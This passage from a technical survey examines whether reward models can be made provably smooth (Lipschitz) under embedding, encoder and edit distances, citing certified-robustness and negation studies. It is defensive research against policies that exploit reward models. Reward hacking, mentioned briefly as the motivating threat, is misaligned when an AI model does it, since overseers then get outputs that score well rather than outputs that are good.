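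On the works of Shakespeare, a model with about 2 million parameters reached 60% accuracy at predicting the next character with a bound below 2. Its loss was lower than that of a published baseline, though the baseline may have been poorly tuned. The method became much more costly at 145 million parameters, still tiny by current standards, on text from the internet:

| Upper bound on L | Training tokens | Accuracy on the next token |
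|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| None (baseline) | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to rule anything out. The true constant is probably far smaller, because the largest internal value observed on a big batch of text was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. But a developer who needs a guarantee can rely only on the proven bound.

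Even the bound of L = 10 would be weak for a reward model. Newhouse and colleagues compute the root mean square of the change in the vector at each position and use the largest as the distance. Their embeddings have a root mean square of at most 1, so two tokens whose vectors are at right angles can be 1.41 apart. Swapping one for the other could then change a score by 14, enough to reverse almost any preference. To keep the change within a tolerance of 0.5, L would have to be at most about 0.35.

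Dividing every score by about 28 would nominally achieve that. The ranking of responses would stay the same, but the Bradley-Terry loss would increase because the predicted preferences would all move towards even odds. If the policy's training method divides by the spread of each group's scores, the rescaling would not change what the policy learns. A useful bound has to come from a smoother function, and this might reduce a reward model's performance less than it did for these language models, since a reward model outputs one number rather than a probability for every token.

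In theory, a Lipschitz transformer can still be expressive. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) constructs transformers whose output has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 with respect to a single token vector, the query, while the rest of the text stays fixed. It proves that they can approximate any function with this property as closely as desired on a bounded region. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find the right parameters. The limit of 1 also applies only to changes in the query. A policy can change any token in its response, and changes to the surrounding text have a separate constant that may be larger.

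### Small shifts and token swaps

Real texts are isolated points in embedding space. Infinitely many other matrices lie between the matrix for "It is safe" and the matrix for "It is unsafe", and none of them corresponds to a text. A gradient describes how the reward changes immediately around a point, but the nearest other text is some distance away.

Suppose that everything in a response stays fixed except one word. Let z run from 0, where the word is "safe", to 1, where it is "unsafe", and let the score along the way be

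r(z) = 4 − 5(3z² − 2z³)

The score is 4 at "safe" and −1 at "unsafe". Its slope is −30z(1 − z), which is 0 at both ends. A gradient penalty computed only at real texts would therefore measure a slope of 0, although swapping the word changes the score by 5. The score changes between the two embeddings, where the slope reaches −7.5.

Conversely, a score can be steep at a real text in a direction that leads to no other token. Penalizing that steepness may flatten the reward model without limiting how much any token swap changes the score.

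The mean value inequality shows what the developer has to control instead. Moving along the straight line from E to E′, the score changes at each point by at most the gradient norm times the distance travelled. Adding up the changes gives

|r(E′) − r(E)| ≤ ‖E′ − E‖ · (largest gradient norm on the line from E to E′)

To guarantee a limit on how much a swap changes the reward in this way, the developer has to bound the gradient along the whole line. A response of 200 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 20 million single-token swaps, each with its own line. To cover swaps at several positions, the developer has to bound the gradient over every matrix whose rows are weighted averages of token vectors. The result quoted by Luo and colleagues requires a convex set, which the set of these matrices is and the set of real texts is not.

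Gulrajani and colleagues took points on lines between samples, so their penalty comes closer to the requirement than one applied only at real texts. But two separate responses usually differ at most positions, so a random point between them mixes nearly every token at once and gives little information about the line for a single swap. Layer-wise bounds cover all the lines, so of the three methods, only they guarantee a limit on how much a swap can change the reward.

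A drawback of norms on token embeddings is that they also restrict the reward model at mixtures of tokens that no policy can write. In principle, this need not affect any score on real text. If the scores of real texts satisfy the Lipschitz condition with constant L, they can be extended to a function on the whole space with the same L. One such function assigns each point z the smallest value of r(y) + L · ‖z − E_y‖ over all texts y, where r(y) is the score of y and E_y is its embedding matrix. But a developer has to find a network that behaves like this function and prove that it does. Measurements by Castin and colleagues suggest that the worst cases, which raise the bound a developer can prove, can lie far from any text. Attention became steeper with length much more slowly on real text than on the inputs they constructed.

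A developer who can do without a guarantee can skip the space between texts and penalise actual swaps:

max(0, |r(E′) − r(E)| / ‖E′ − E‖ − L)²

Here E and E′ both represent real texts. The penalty needs no gradient with respect to the embeddings, and it would penalize the drop from 4 to −1 in the example. It covers only the swaps the developer tries. One response has 20 million candidates, so the choice of swaps matters as much as the strength of the penalty.

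## Distances between representations of whole texts

A developer can turn each text into a single vector and measure the distance between the vectors. The vector can be the reward model's final hidden state, which the model computes just before the score, or it can come from a separate sentence encoder, a model trained to give related texts similar vectors. Every ordinary reward model is smooth under the distance between its own hidden states, but requiring smoothness under a sentence encoder's distance can rule out correct scores.

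### The reward model's own hidden state

An ordinary reward model is a language model with a linear head, which is one learned vector u. The language model reads the prompt and the response y and produces a hidden state h(y) at the last token. The score is the inner product of the two vectors:

r(y) = ⟨u, h(y)⟩ = u₁h₁(y) + u₂h₂(y) + …

For two responses to the same prompt, the score difference is therefore ⟨u, h(y) − h(y′)⟩. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, so

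|r(y) − r(y′)| ≤ ‖u‖ · ‖h(y) − h(y′)‖

This is a Lipschitz condition with L = ‖u‖. It holds for every reward model with a linear head, including one that a policy has thoroughly hacked. If adding the word "galactic" to a story raises its score by 5 and ‖u‖ = 1, the word must move the hidden state by at least 5. The inequality doesn't limit how far a change in the text can move the hidden state, so it doesn't prevent such jumps in score.

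A smaller ‖u‖ does not guarantee a smoother score, because the scale of the hidden states is as arbitrary as that of token embeddings. The developer also has to control the map from text to hidden state. If the hidden state changes by at most K per unit of some distance between texts, the score changes by at most ‖u‖ · K. But the developer still has to choose that distance, which was the original problem, and now has the extra work of bounding every layer.

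The distance between hidden states also includes differences that the head ignores. Suppose u = (1, 0), and a correct answer has the hidden state (4, 0), its French translation (4, 3) and a wrong answer (2, 0). Their scores are 4, 4 and 2, as they should be. But the correct answer is 3 away from its translation (the tie pair) and 2 away from the wrong answer (the contrast pair), so the distance fails the test of fit. Counting only differences along u would fix this, but the distance would then be |r(y) − r(y′)|, and any function is smooth when distance is measured by its own output.

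### How explicit and implicit reward models generalise

Hidden states do affect how a reward model scores responses it has not seen. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two kinds of reward model built from the same language model. An explicit reward model has the linear head described above. An implicit reward model has no head and calculates its score from probabilities:

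r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

Here π is the language model being trained, π_ref is normally a copy of it from before training, and β is a constant. Both kinds learn from the same preference pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss.

The researchers worked out how one update on a pair (y⁺, y⁻) changes the score of some other response ȳ, assuming that the hidden states stay fixed. For the explicit model,

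change in r(ȳ) = η · g · ⟨h(ȳ), h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)⟩

where η is the step size and g = σ(r(y⁻) − r(y⁺)) is larger the more the model favours the wrong response. The score of ȳ rises if its hidden state lines up better with that of y⁺ than with that of y⁻. The words of ȳ matter only through its hidden state, so a paraphrase that shares no words with y⁺ can still benefit.

In the implicit model, the exact words matter. Suppose a language model answers a question with "Yes" 40% of the time, "No" 30%, "Sure" 20% and "Never" 10%, and the training pair prefers "Yes" to "No". An update raises the model's raw output for "Yes" by one small unit, lowers the one for "No" by the same amount, and leaves the other two alone. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the log-probabilities change by about +0.9 units for "Yes", −1.1 for "No", and −0.1 for both "Sure" and "Never". "Sure" therefore loses as much reward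 as "Never", even though it means the same as "Yes".

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for one-token responses and fixed hidden states. The implicit model stays at 50% accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens however long it trains, while the explicit model can rank them correctly if the hidden states are well arranged. With longer responses, the implicit model's update compares every token of ȳ with every token of the training responses. The comparison tends to lower the score of ȳ when a token of ȳ differs from one in y⁺ but could plausibly replace it.

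In the experiments, the hidden states were free to change. One experiment used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with four agreeing and four disagreeing responses written by hand. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones fell to about 2%, far worse than guessing.

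A larger experiment used three random seeds and six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained reward models on general chat (the UltraFeedback dataset) or on mathematics (RewardMATH). To test rewording, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the chat responses or translate them into French or Spanish.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
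| Chat | Chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics, same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics, another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

An explicit reward model generalizes to responses with similar hidden states, while an implicit one relies more on shared tokens. The explicit model is therefore the better starting point if paraphrases should score alike. It is still far from invariant, since rewording lowered the chat-trained models' accuracy by almost 9 points. When the subject changed, the implicit models did better, and the paper does not settle why. These figures measure ranking, so they don't bound the difference between two paraphrases' scores.

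Answers that differ in merit can also have similar hidden states. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, collected 491 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer that end in the same four words. In one pair, the answers name different actors and then both continue "played the role in the film". The final hidden states of the language model Llama-3.1-8B had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 within pairs, on a scale where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Reward model training changes the hidden states, so it can make those of such pairs less similar.

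### Using a frozen sentence encoder

A frozen encoder does not change during training, so two texts stay equally far apart in every round of co-training. The reward model cannot meet the constraint by moving the vectors. If φ(y) is the encoder's vector for y, scaled to length 1, and c is the cosine similarity of two such vectors, their distance is

‖φ(y) − φ(y′)‖ = √(2 − 2c)

A cosine of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.2, and a cosine of 0.5 gives a distance of 1. Many tools instead use 1 minus the cosine, which violates the triangle inequality. For vectors at 0°, 45° and 90°, it gives 0.29 for each 45° step but 1 for the full 90°, which is more than the two steps combined.

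The developer can impose the constraint with the same kind of penalty as for token swaps, but the penalty again covers only the pairs tried in training. To guarantee the constraint for all texts, the developer can make φ(y) the reward model's only input and apply a linear head w. The earlier inequality then gives L = ‖w‖, which is a real restriction here because φ is fixed. The drawback is that a change in the text can affect the reward only to the extent that it moves the encoder's vector.

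### Negated sentences and altered numbers

Negating a text often moves its vector very little. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives the example of a headline saying that polar bear DNA may help fight obesity. Across nine encoders, the headline's cosine similarity was between 0.82 and 0.95 with a close paraphrase and between 0.93 and 0.97 with its negation. The negation was closer than the paraphrase for eight encoders, and the two were equally close for the other.

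This example is worse than average. In a larger test on pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the encoders put the paraphrase closer than the negation about 77% of the time. When the other sentence was on a different topic or had little in common with the original, the negation was closer 99% of the time. Cao concludes that these encoders prioritize topic and sentence structure over negation.

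*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using SONAR, a multilingual sentence encoder. In a long sentence saying that additional funding "may be available", changing the phrase to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98. A smoothness constraint based on this cosine would therefore allow a reward model a smaller difference in reward for the negation than for the added emphasis.

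These cosines correspond to distances of 0.28 for the harmless change and 0.20 for the negation. Suppose the original sentence is true and the harmless change should move its score by no more than 0.5. Then L can be at most 0.5/0.28, or about 1.8, and the true sentence can outscore the false one by at most 0.35. The reward model could predict that at most 59% of people prefer the true sentence, and a policy would lose almost no reward by producing the false one. A gap of 2 between the two sentences would need L = 10, which would let the harmless change move the score by up to 2.8.

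Cosine similarity also misses many changes of meaning other than negation. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited a deployed check meant to flag any rewrite that changed the meaning of an instruction. The check compared the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and the rewrite with a fixed threshold, and it caught none of 56 harmful edits. One edit changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", with a cosine of 0.96. The encoder did worst on weakened obligations, such as "must" changed to "should", and on altered quantities or units.

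Cosine similarity to the original ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997 for the harmful edits and from 0.869 to 0.993 for 15 faithful rewrites. If L is low enough to keep the score of the most distant faithful rewrite within 0.5 of its original's score, the closest harmful edit can change the score by at most 0.024.

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tests how well encoders capture numbers, using 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a figure. For the question of who owns over 15% of a company, one answer gives an investor a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. The thirteen encoders placed the question closer to the correct answer 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Encoders built from large language models averaged 56%, and the best result on any number format was 74%. The test compares questions with answers, so it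 does not measure how far apart the two answers are. But it does show that any shift a figure causes in an answer's representation is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

Long responses probably make this worse. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) encodes a text of several sentences as a weighted average of the sentence vectors. In a response of ten equally weighted sentences, a negation that moves one sentence's vector by 0.2 moves the average by only 0.02 before rescaling. A score gap of 2 would then require an L of about 100.

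### Does the encoder miss the difference?

The same paper points out that trained encoders do not give unrelated texts a cosine near 0, and in Cao's data some encoders scored even unrelated sentences at 0.6 or higher. A raw cosine of 0.95 can therefore indicate different degrees of similarity in different encoders. The test of fit avoids this problem because it compares distances within one encoder.

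Frias raises a more serious objection. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but restate it by replacing nearly all the words, so an encoder that responds to wording will place the reversal closer to the original than the restatement. Across nine encoder set-ups and 20 instructions, faithful restatements always moved the vector farther than reversals did, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that kept equal shares of the original words, the two best encoders gave the paraphrase the higher cosine similarity in 79% to 90% of comparisons. The encoder in the deployed system did no better than chance. The samples were small, with ten pairs per category.

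So the better encoders do detect reversals of meaning, but this is of limited help to a reward model. A policy can change one word in a false answer or every word in a true one, and the distance has to work for both kinds of change.

Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, give another reason not to equate a high cosine with missing information. They computed several vectors for the same sentence, including the average of its token vectors and the vector of a special token that represents the whole sentence. In two of the four language models, these two vectors were almost at right angles, yet linear classifiers performed about equally well on both across a benchmark of 216 language tasks. They conclude that linguistic information lies in weighted combinations of dimensions, which the cosine does not reflect.

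A linear head could therefore detect a negation despite a cosine similarity of 0.98 by putting large weights on the few combinations that change. But large weights make ‖w‖ large, which the constraint forbids.

### Encoders trained to separate near-misses

In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh (2023) trained an encoder on pairs of paraphrased and negated sentences to make it more sensitive to negation. Its sensitivity to negation on a diagnostic test rose from 0.14 to 0.65, but its sensitivity to replaced numbers barely changed, from 0.01 to 0.02, and its sensitivity to replaced names fell from 0.12 to 0.04.

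Cao leaves the encoder unchanged and reweights its dimensions. For each dimension k, the method calculates how much more it adds to the cosine between a sentence and its paraphrase than to the cosine between the sentence and its negation. The average of this difference over many examples is v̄ₖ, and the dimension's weight is proportional to exp(a · v̄ₖ), where a sets how strongly to favour the useful dimensions. On simple negations, average accuracy rose from 77% to 82%. On a harder test that mixes negations with antonyms and offers three choices, it rose from 59% to 75% with 1,000 training examples. Weights learned only from simple negations raised accuracy on the harder test by just 2 points.

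Training an encoder to separate texts better can make it worse at other tasks. Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, trained four encoders with added examples of negation, swapped roles ("the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog") and reversed spatial relations. Performance on search tasks fell by 8% to 9% in three encoders and by 40% in the fourth. The training moved negated and spatially reversed sentences further from the originals, but the gain for swapped roles was less clear.

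Their explanation draws on earlier work about the geometry of cosine similarity. If a sentence's vector must stay close to the vectors of everything the sentence mentions, it ends up near their sum, which does not depend on order. A reward model does not need to search documents, so a developer may accept a loss in search performance. But the ability to group related texts also keeps paraphrases close together.

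Ralev and colleagues had more success with a small transformer that takes as input the cosines between every token of one text and every token of the other. It separated near-misses well when they trained it together with the encoder. But a learned comparison need not obey the triangle inequality or give zero for identical texts, so a developer who wants a metric would have to enforce these properties separately.

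Hoche and colleagues' method comes closest to suiting a reward model. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer each of 3,160 factual questions ten times, and another language model marked the answers against a reference. They then trained an encoder to place two correct answers to a question closer together than a correct and an incorrect one. The encoder takes the question as input along with each answer, so the distance between two responses can depend on the prompt.

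They tested the encoder before and after this training on answers with one fact changed, such as "Alfred Wallace" for "Charles Darwin", and on full sentences paired with bare answers, such as "Paris". The distances below are calculated from the average cosines.

| Pair | Cosine before → after | Distance before → after |
|---|---|---|
| One fact altered (contrast) | 0.91 → 0.45 | 0.42 → 1.05 |
| Full sentence and bare answer (tie) | 0.36 → 0.57 | 1.13 → 0.92 |

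Before training, the contrast pairs were 0.4 times as far apart as the tie pairs, and afterwards they were 1.1 times as far apart. This is a large improvement, but a required reward gap of 2 and a tolerance of 0.5 require a ratio of 4. If L is low enough to keep the rewards of the average tie pair within 0.5 of each other, the rewards of the average contrast pair can differ by at most 0.57, which gives a predicted preference of 64%. The actual requirement is stricter than this comparison of averages because it depends on the closest contrast pair and the farthest tie pair.

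Part of the shortfall may come from the training objective, which has no further effect once the cosine for the correct pair exceeds that for the incorrect pair by 0.2. Cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 meet this margin, but the corresponding distances are 0.63 and 0.89, which differ by a factor of only 1.4. A developer could train directly for a factor of 4.

The harder problem is getting the labels. A factual question has a reference answer, but for counselling or story writing, someone would first have to judge how good the responses are, and the encoder would learn any mistakes in those judgments.

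A developer should also test a repaired encoder on texts from a different source. Frias tried to repair the deployed check with a rule that combined the cosine with the share of words in common. Frias fitted the rule on one set of texts and tested it on two others. Its accuracy, averaged over harmful and faithful rewrites, was 75% on the project's own test texts but only 53% on texts written separately.

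## Edit distance

Edit distance compares texts without an encoder, so the distance between two responses stays the same however much co-training changes the reward model. It measures only wording, so in the battery example the negation is closer to the original answer than the paraphrase is. But it lets a developer prove limits on how much an actual change to the text can change its score.

### Characters, words and tokens

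A program can compute the edit (Levenshtein) distance d(y, y′) from left to right. If the two texts start with the same unit, it drops that unit from both and continues. If they start with different units, it tries a deletion, an insertion and a substitution, and the distance is 1 plus the smallest of the three remaining distances. When one text runs out, the distance is the number of units left in the other. If the program stores intermediate results, comparing two 200-word responses word by word takes about 40,000 steps.

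The unit of editing can be a character, a word or a token, and this choice affects how much the reward can change under the same L. Suppose a response contains the word "safe" and L = 0.5.

| "safe" becomes | Character edits | Largest score change | Word edits | Largest score change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sfe" | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "unsafe" | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "harmless" | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |

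Character-level edit distance keeps typing errors close to the original, but in this example it also puts the opposite three times closer than the synonym. Word-level edit distance puts all three changes equally far from the original.

A limit per word edit also limits the effect of a character edit. One character edit can alter at most two words, as when inserting a space turns "nowhere" into "now here", so a limit of L per word edit allows at most 2L per character edit. A limit per character edit gives a much weaker limit per word edit. Replacing a ten-letter word can take ten character edits, so a limit of L per character edit may allow 10L for that word.

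There is good reason to count edits in tokens, because tokens are the units a policy outputs. But the distance then depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A misspelling can split one token into three, so a single wrong letter may count as three edits. If the policy and the reward model have different tokenizers, the developer has to pick one for measuring distance and use it throughout.

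### Checking one edit at a time

Under edit distance, the Lipschitz condition reduces to a condition on single edits. A reward model has a Lipschitz constant of at most L exactly when

|r(u) − r(v)| ≤ L for all texts u and v that are one edit apart

One direction is immediate, because the Lipschitz condition with d(u, v) = 1 is this inequality. For the other, take two texts y and y′ at distance k. By the definition of edit distance, a chain of texts z₀, z₁, …, z_k leads from y to y′ with one edit at each step. The score changes by at most L at each step, so it changes by at most kL = L · d(y, y′) in total.

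The texts along the chain can be nonsense. Four word edits turn "Call a doctor now" into "Wait until tomorrow", and one route passes through "Wait a doctor now", "Wait until doctor now" and "Wait until tomorrow now". The proof requires the limit to hold at every step. If a developer enforces the limit only between sensible texts, it doesn't cover the steps through nonsense, and the scores of the two sensible answers can differ by any amount.

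This conflicts with ordinary training, which may teach a reward model to score garbled text very low. If a good answer scores 5 and one wrong word drops it to −10, L is at least 15, even if scores vary smoothly among sensible answers. In principle, including nonsense strings need not raise L, because the extension formula given for embeddings also works here. But the trained network has to stay smooth on strings that its preference data rarely contain.

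A developer who doesn't need a guarantee can extend the earlier penalty on token swaps to randomly chosen insertions, deletions and substitutions. The developer should apply some of these edits to texts that previous edits have damaged.

Trying every edit is feasible only for small cases. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did it for character edits on AG-News, a collection of news articles, where one article can have 85,686 variants at distance 1. Checking an article took 15 to 29 seconds on average, and they could not feasibly check distance 2. Even a complete check covers only the texts near one article, while the Lipschitz condition applies to every pair of texts.

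### Carrying edit distance through a network

Abad Rocamora and colleagues' method, LipsLev, avoids the search by bounding the Lipschitz constant of each layer. It applies to convolutional classifiers, which turn each character into a vector, compute new vectors from a sliding window of neighbouring ones, sum the results over all positions, and calculate a score for each class.

After the first step, the network works with vectors instead of characters, so the Levenshtein distance no longer applies. The researchers replace it with the ERP distance (edit distance with real penalty), which compares sequences of vectors. Inserting or deleting a vector a adds its length ‖a‖ to the total, and substituting b for a adds ‖a − b‖. The distance is the lowest total over all ways of turning one sequence into the other.

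The ERP distance between the sequences (3, 5) and (3, 1, 5), where each vector is a single number, is 1, because inserting the 1 adds 1 to the distance. Comparing them position by position, with a zero added to the end of the shorter sequence, would give 0 + 4 + 5 = 9. For one-hot vectors, with length measured by the largest absolute entry, the ERP distance equals the Levenshtein distance. In general, ERP distance is only a pseudometric, because inserting a zero vector adds nothing to the distance.

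Each stage of the network can then increase the distance by a limited factor:

- One character edit moves the sequence of embeddings by at most M(E), which is the length of the longest embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater.
- A convolutional layer multiplies the distance by at most M(K), the sum of the norms of its weight matrices, one for each position in the window.
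- The activation function (ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero) and the sum over positions do not increase the distance.
- The last layer multiplies it by at most ‖w_a − w_b‖, where w_a and w_b are the weight vectors for classes a and b.

If g(y) is the score of class a minus the score of class b, then

|g(y) − g(y′)| ≤ ‖w_a − w_b‖ · M(K₁) · … · M(K_l) · M(E) · d(y, y′)

for a network with l convolutional layers. A reward model of the same design has one output, so its own weight vector u takes the place of w_a − w_b.

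The certified radius is the number of edits that provably cannot change the predicted class. It is the smallest value, over all rival classes, of the margin g(y) divided by the Lipschitz constant and rounded down. With M(E) = 2, one convolutional layer with M(K) = 1.5, and ‖w_a − w_b‖ = 1, the constant is 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 3, so a margin of 7 gives a radius of 2. Computing the radius takes only one pass through the network.

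An ordinary classifier's constant is too large for this to be useful. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, a normally trained network was 87.2% accurate but had a constant of 129, and the method could not certify any of its predictions. Penalising the constant during training either left the predictions uncertified or pushed the network towards giving every sentence the same label. The researchers therefore divide each layer's output by its factor, which keeps the constant at or below 1 throughout training. The resulting network was 66.6% accurate on SST-2, with 7.2% of sentences both correctly classified and certified at distance 1.

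Results on AG-News were better. Verified accuracy is the share of articles that the network classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying correctly.

| AG-News, character edits | No edits | 1 edit | 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified by LipsLev | 74.80% | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| Still correct after a strong attack | 74.80% | 62.20% | 46.47% |

The exhaustive check showed that the true figure at distance 1 was 62.07%. The bound is therefore too loose to certify more than a third of the articles that no single edit can flip. The method took about a hundredth of a second per article. Verified accuracy at distance 2 ranged from 1.83% on SST-2 to 75.33% on fake news detection, which had only 50 test articles. Longer texts were easier to certify, probably because one character matters less in them.

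The networks in these experiments had a single convolutional layer, and adding layers lowered both ordinary and verified accuracy. Nearly all current reward models are transformers, which the method does not cover. One obstacle is self-attention, which has no global Lipschitz constant. Another is the tokenizer, because nobody has bounded how much a single-character edit can change its output. Transformers that read single characters avoid the tokenizer but have done poorly on such tasks.

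No one seems to have extended the method to transformers yet. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds, still describes it as a first step towards certifying language models. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies large language models, but under the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two texts of equal length differ. Such a certificate covers substitutions but not the insertion of even one word.

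### Certificates from random deletion

Transformers can get a certificate under edit distance by changing the input instead of the network's architecture. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) deletes each word of a text at random with probability p, usually 80% to 95%, and uses a classifier to label what is left. It repeats this thousands of times and outputs the most common label. The classifier is first trained on such fragments so that it can label a text from a few scattered words.

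Suppose two texts differ in one word. The deletion removes that word with probability p, and the remaining text then has the same distribution in both cases. One edit can therefore change a class's share of the votes by at most 1 − p, and k edits by at most 1 − pᵏ. The prediction is safe as long as this bound is no more than half the gap between the leading class and the runner-up. With p = 0.9 and vote shares of 95% and 5%, half the gap is 0.45. Five edits can shift a share by at most 0.41 and six by at most 0.47, so the certified radius is 5.

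The classifier in their experiments was RoBERTa, a transformer.

| Task | Deletion rate | Accuracy, ordinary → smoothed | Median certified radius (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 80% | 94.84% → 93.33% | 2 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90% | 93.47% → 88.26% | 2 |
| Spam | 90% | 98.02% → 97.81% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 90% | 99.16% → 98.28% | 6 |
| Satirical news (SatNews) | 95% | 94.22% → 92.07% | 8 |

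A unanimous vote at a 90% deletion rate certifies only 6 edits, and in two of these tasks the typical text reached that maximum. Film reviews lost the most accuracy. Huang and colleagues attribute this to how much single words such as "not" can matter in a review. A text's merit often depends on single words too, so the results for a reward model may be closer to those for film reviews than to those for spam.

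The guarantee is probabilistic. Nobody can compute the exact vote shares for a long text, because the number of possible fragments doubles with every word. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 fragments to make the prediction and another 4,000 to estimate the vote shares, with a confidence level of 95%. Sampling error can make a certificate wrong, with a probability of at most 5% for each text. The guarantee covers only the majority vote, not the underlying classifier on its own.

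Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared their method with an earlier version of random deletion, applied to characters. Random deletion certified fewer articles than their method on AG-News (4.6% against 38.8% at distance 1) but more sentences on SST-2 (22.4% against 14.6%). They ran random deletion on their own small networks, apparently without training them on fragments, so the comparison probably understates how well it can perform.

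A fixed deletion rate suits some text lengths better than others. At 90%, a 30-word text keeps about three words, while a 300-word text keeps about 30 and could lose more. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) let the rate rise with length, which increased the average certified radius by more than 50% and lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. They concede that edit distance is still a form-based proxy for changes that preserve meaning.

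The argument also carries over to reward models. If a reward model's scores always lie between a and b, its average score over random deletions satisfies the Lipschitz condition under word edits with

L = (b − a)(1 − p)

The single-edit rule extends this to every distance, for any architecture. For scores from 0 to 10 and a deletion rate of 90%, the Lipschitz constant L is 1.

However, the reward model has to judge a response from fragments that each contain a tenth of its words, and any given "not" is missing from 90% of them. Scoring 1,000 fragments for each of 16 responses takes 16,000 evaluations per prompt, and the policy still trains on an estimate whose standard error can be as large as 0.16.

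Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, reduce the computation needed for certification. They run a slow certificate on a few hundred unlabelled texts and use the results to set a confidence threshold for a much faster test. The fast test needs one pass per text, although choosing the label still takes 50. On AG-News, the slow certificate covered 84.7% of texts at one edit and 75.2% at two, counting only correct predictions. The fast test, which allowed only insertions, covered 66.3% and 43.6%.

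The certificate that needs less computation guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of future texts will change label and still pass, but it gives no guarantee for any individual text. It assumes that, before any tampering, future texts come from the same distribution as the calibration texts. The distribution of a policy's responses keeps changing during training, so a developer would have to recalibrate the threshold repeatedly. Even then, the average could hide failures among the particular responses the policy has learned to favour.

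### From certified scores to certified preferences

A classifier's certificate concerns one text, but a preference involves two, and both can change. Suppose y⁺ outscores y⁻ by a certain margin, and each may receive up to k edits. In the worst case, the score of y⁺ falls by kL and the score of y⁻ rises by kL. At least

margin − 2kL

remains, so the Lipschitz condition guarantees the order only if the margin exceeds 2kL. With a margin of 2 and L = 0.25, the order is safe for up to three edits to each response. After three edits to each, the margin may have shrunk to 0.5, and the predicted preference from 88% to 62%. If only one of the responses can change, the requirement falls to kL, and seven edits are safe.

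With the randomly thinned reward model above, where L = 1, a margin of 2 does not certify even one edit to each response.

Lowering L does not always help, because it also lowers the largest possible margin. If two responses are D edits apart, their scores can differ by at most L · D, so for any L, the margin can exceed 2kL only if k is less than D/2. If a true answer and a false one differ in a single word, their order cannot be certified when each may receive an edit, because one edit can turn either answer into the other.

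### Smoothness from one token to the next

Appending a token is also an edit, and one recent method smooths a reward model under this edit alone. Most reward models learn only from the score at the last token of a response, although the network computes an output at every token. Those earlier outputs are close to noise. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trains them to predict the final score, in a method called temporally coherent reward modelling. One of its two added penalties is

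Σ (r(y₁…y_{k−1}) − r(y₁…y_k))²

where y₁…y_k is the response up to its k-th token and the sum runs over all tokens. The other penalises the squared difference between each intermediate score and the final one.

Successive prefixes are one token edit apart, so the formula penalises the same single-edit differences in reward that a Lipschitz condition limits. But it penalises the sum of their squares and doesn't cap any individual difference. It also covers only the prefixes of training responses.

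The update treats the longer prefix's score as a fixed target and moves only the shorter prefix's score towards it. Ideally, each score then equals the average of the scores that could follow, so the score can still change sharply at an unpredictable token. In that case, the expected squared changes from one prefix to the next add up to the variance of the final score. Good and bad responses must end with different scores, so the score must change somewhere along the way.

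Nikulkov acknowledges the resulting tension. Most tokens are filler and should hardly affect the score, but some carry real information, and the penalty applies to both kinds equally because preference data do not mark which is which. The weight of the penalty controls the compromise. With this penalty alone, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B gave these results:

| Weight | Accuracy on full responses | Accuracy on first halves | Mean squared step |
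|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6% | 53.4% | 7.98 |
| 0.1 | 92.4% | 61.1% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 91.9% | 75.5% | 0.03 |
| 10 | 87.3% | 76.7% | 0.01 |

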